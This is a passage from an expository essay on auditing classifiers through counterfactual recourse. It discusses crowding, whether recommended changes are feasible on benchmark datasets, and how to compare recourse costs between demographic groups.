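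The 2025 version, *Collective Counterfactual Explanations*, addresses crowding more directly by adding a model of how the population behaves and penalising recommendations that would push it away from equilibrium. In an audit, crowding matters most if one group has many more rejected members than the other, because advice that works for one person may then fail for the larger group.

### Whether people could make the changes

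The nearest accepted point is often one that the rejected group cannot reach. In the California data, Valero-Leal and colleagues mapped a group of houses from the "cheap" class to the "expensive" class. Under strict limits, a large part of the change was a shift south of about 0.7 standard deviations of latitude. The transport map is a fair description of how the classifier works, but it doesn't help a homeowner, who cannot move a house south.

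Distortion limits don't solve this, because a group can keep its shape perfectly while moving somewhere impossible. FACEGroup's rules are more useful. When Fragkathoulas and colleagues checked an existing method's recommendations on the Adult dataset against their graph, only one of 421 was feasible. Part of that failure comes from their requirement that every step be close to a real person, but the other rules also matter. On German Credit, dropping them raised the same method's feasible share from 26% to 74%.

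Someone still has to write the rules for which changes are allowed. The rules for German Credit forbid changing marital status, while the rules for Adult allow it, so a woman's recourse in Adult can include getting married. Allowing age to rise is reasonable in principle, but having to wait ten years is close to having no recourse. An auditor could set a time limit and count any change that takes longer as infeasible.

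Changing one feature may also change others. A person who goes back to university gains a degree but may lose income and work experience. None of these methods models such effects, so a change that is small in the data can be difficult for a person to make.

### Whether the costs should be equal

Approval rates don't measure how far rejected people are from being accepted. Suppose a lender approves half of each group, but the rejected members of one group need 1 more point and those of the other need 5. Demographic parity holds, yet the rejected members of the second group have much worse prospects. The best argument for using equal recourse cost as a standard is that comparing recourse costs reveals this difference.

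The average change that rejected people need for approval can rise when a group's treatment improves. If three rejected applicants need 1, 1 and 4 more points, their average is 2. Approving the first two raises the average to 4, although nobody is worse off. A lender could also reduce a measured disparity by rejecting more people who only just qualify in the group with the higher average.

The comparison between groups also depends on whom the average includes. Suppose 10 of 100 people in group A are rejected and need 2 points each to cross the boundary, while 50 of 100 in group B are rejected and need 1 point each. Averaged over rejected people only, the required change is twice as large for group A. Averaged over everyone, with accepted people counted as zero, it is 0.2 points for group A and 0.5 for group B. The second average seems the better headline figure because it is harder to manipulate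 and reflects both how many people are rejected and how far they are from the boundary. An auditor should still publish those two parts separately.

Two groups at the same distance from the decision boundary may not need the same effort to cross it. An extra $5,000 of income takes more hours of work for someone on a lower wage, so measuring distance in dollars understates the burden on a group whose wages are lower because of discrimination elsewhere. Measuring it in hours would show the difference, but requires data that lenders rarely have.

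Whether a difference in effort is justified depends on whether the features behind it predict repayment, as with a gap in approval rates. Even a perfect measure of effort wouldn't show this, so the auditor should report both the distance and which features account for it.
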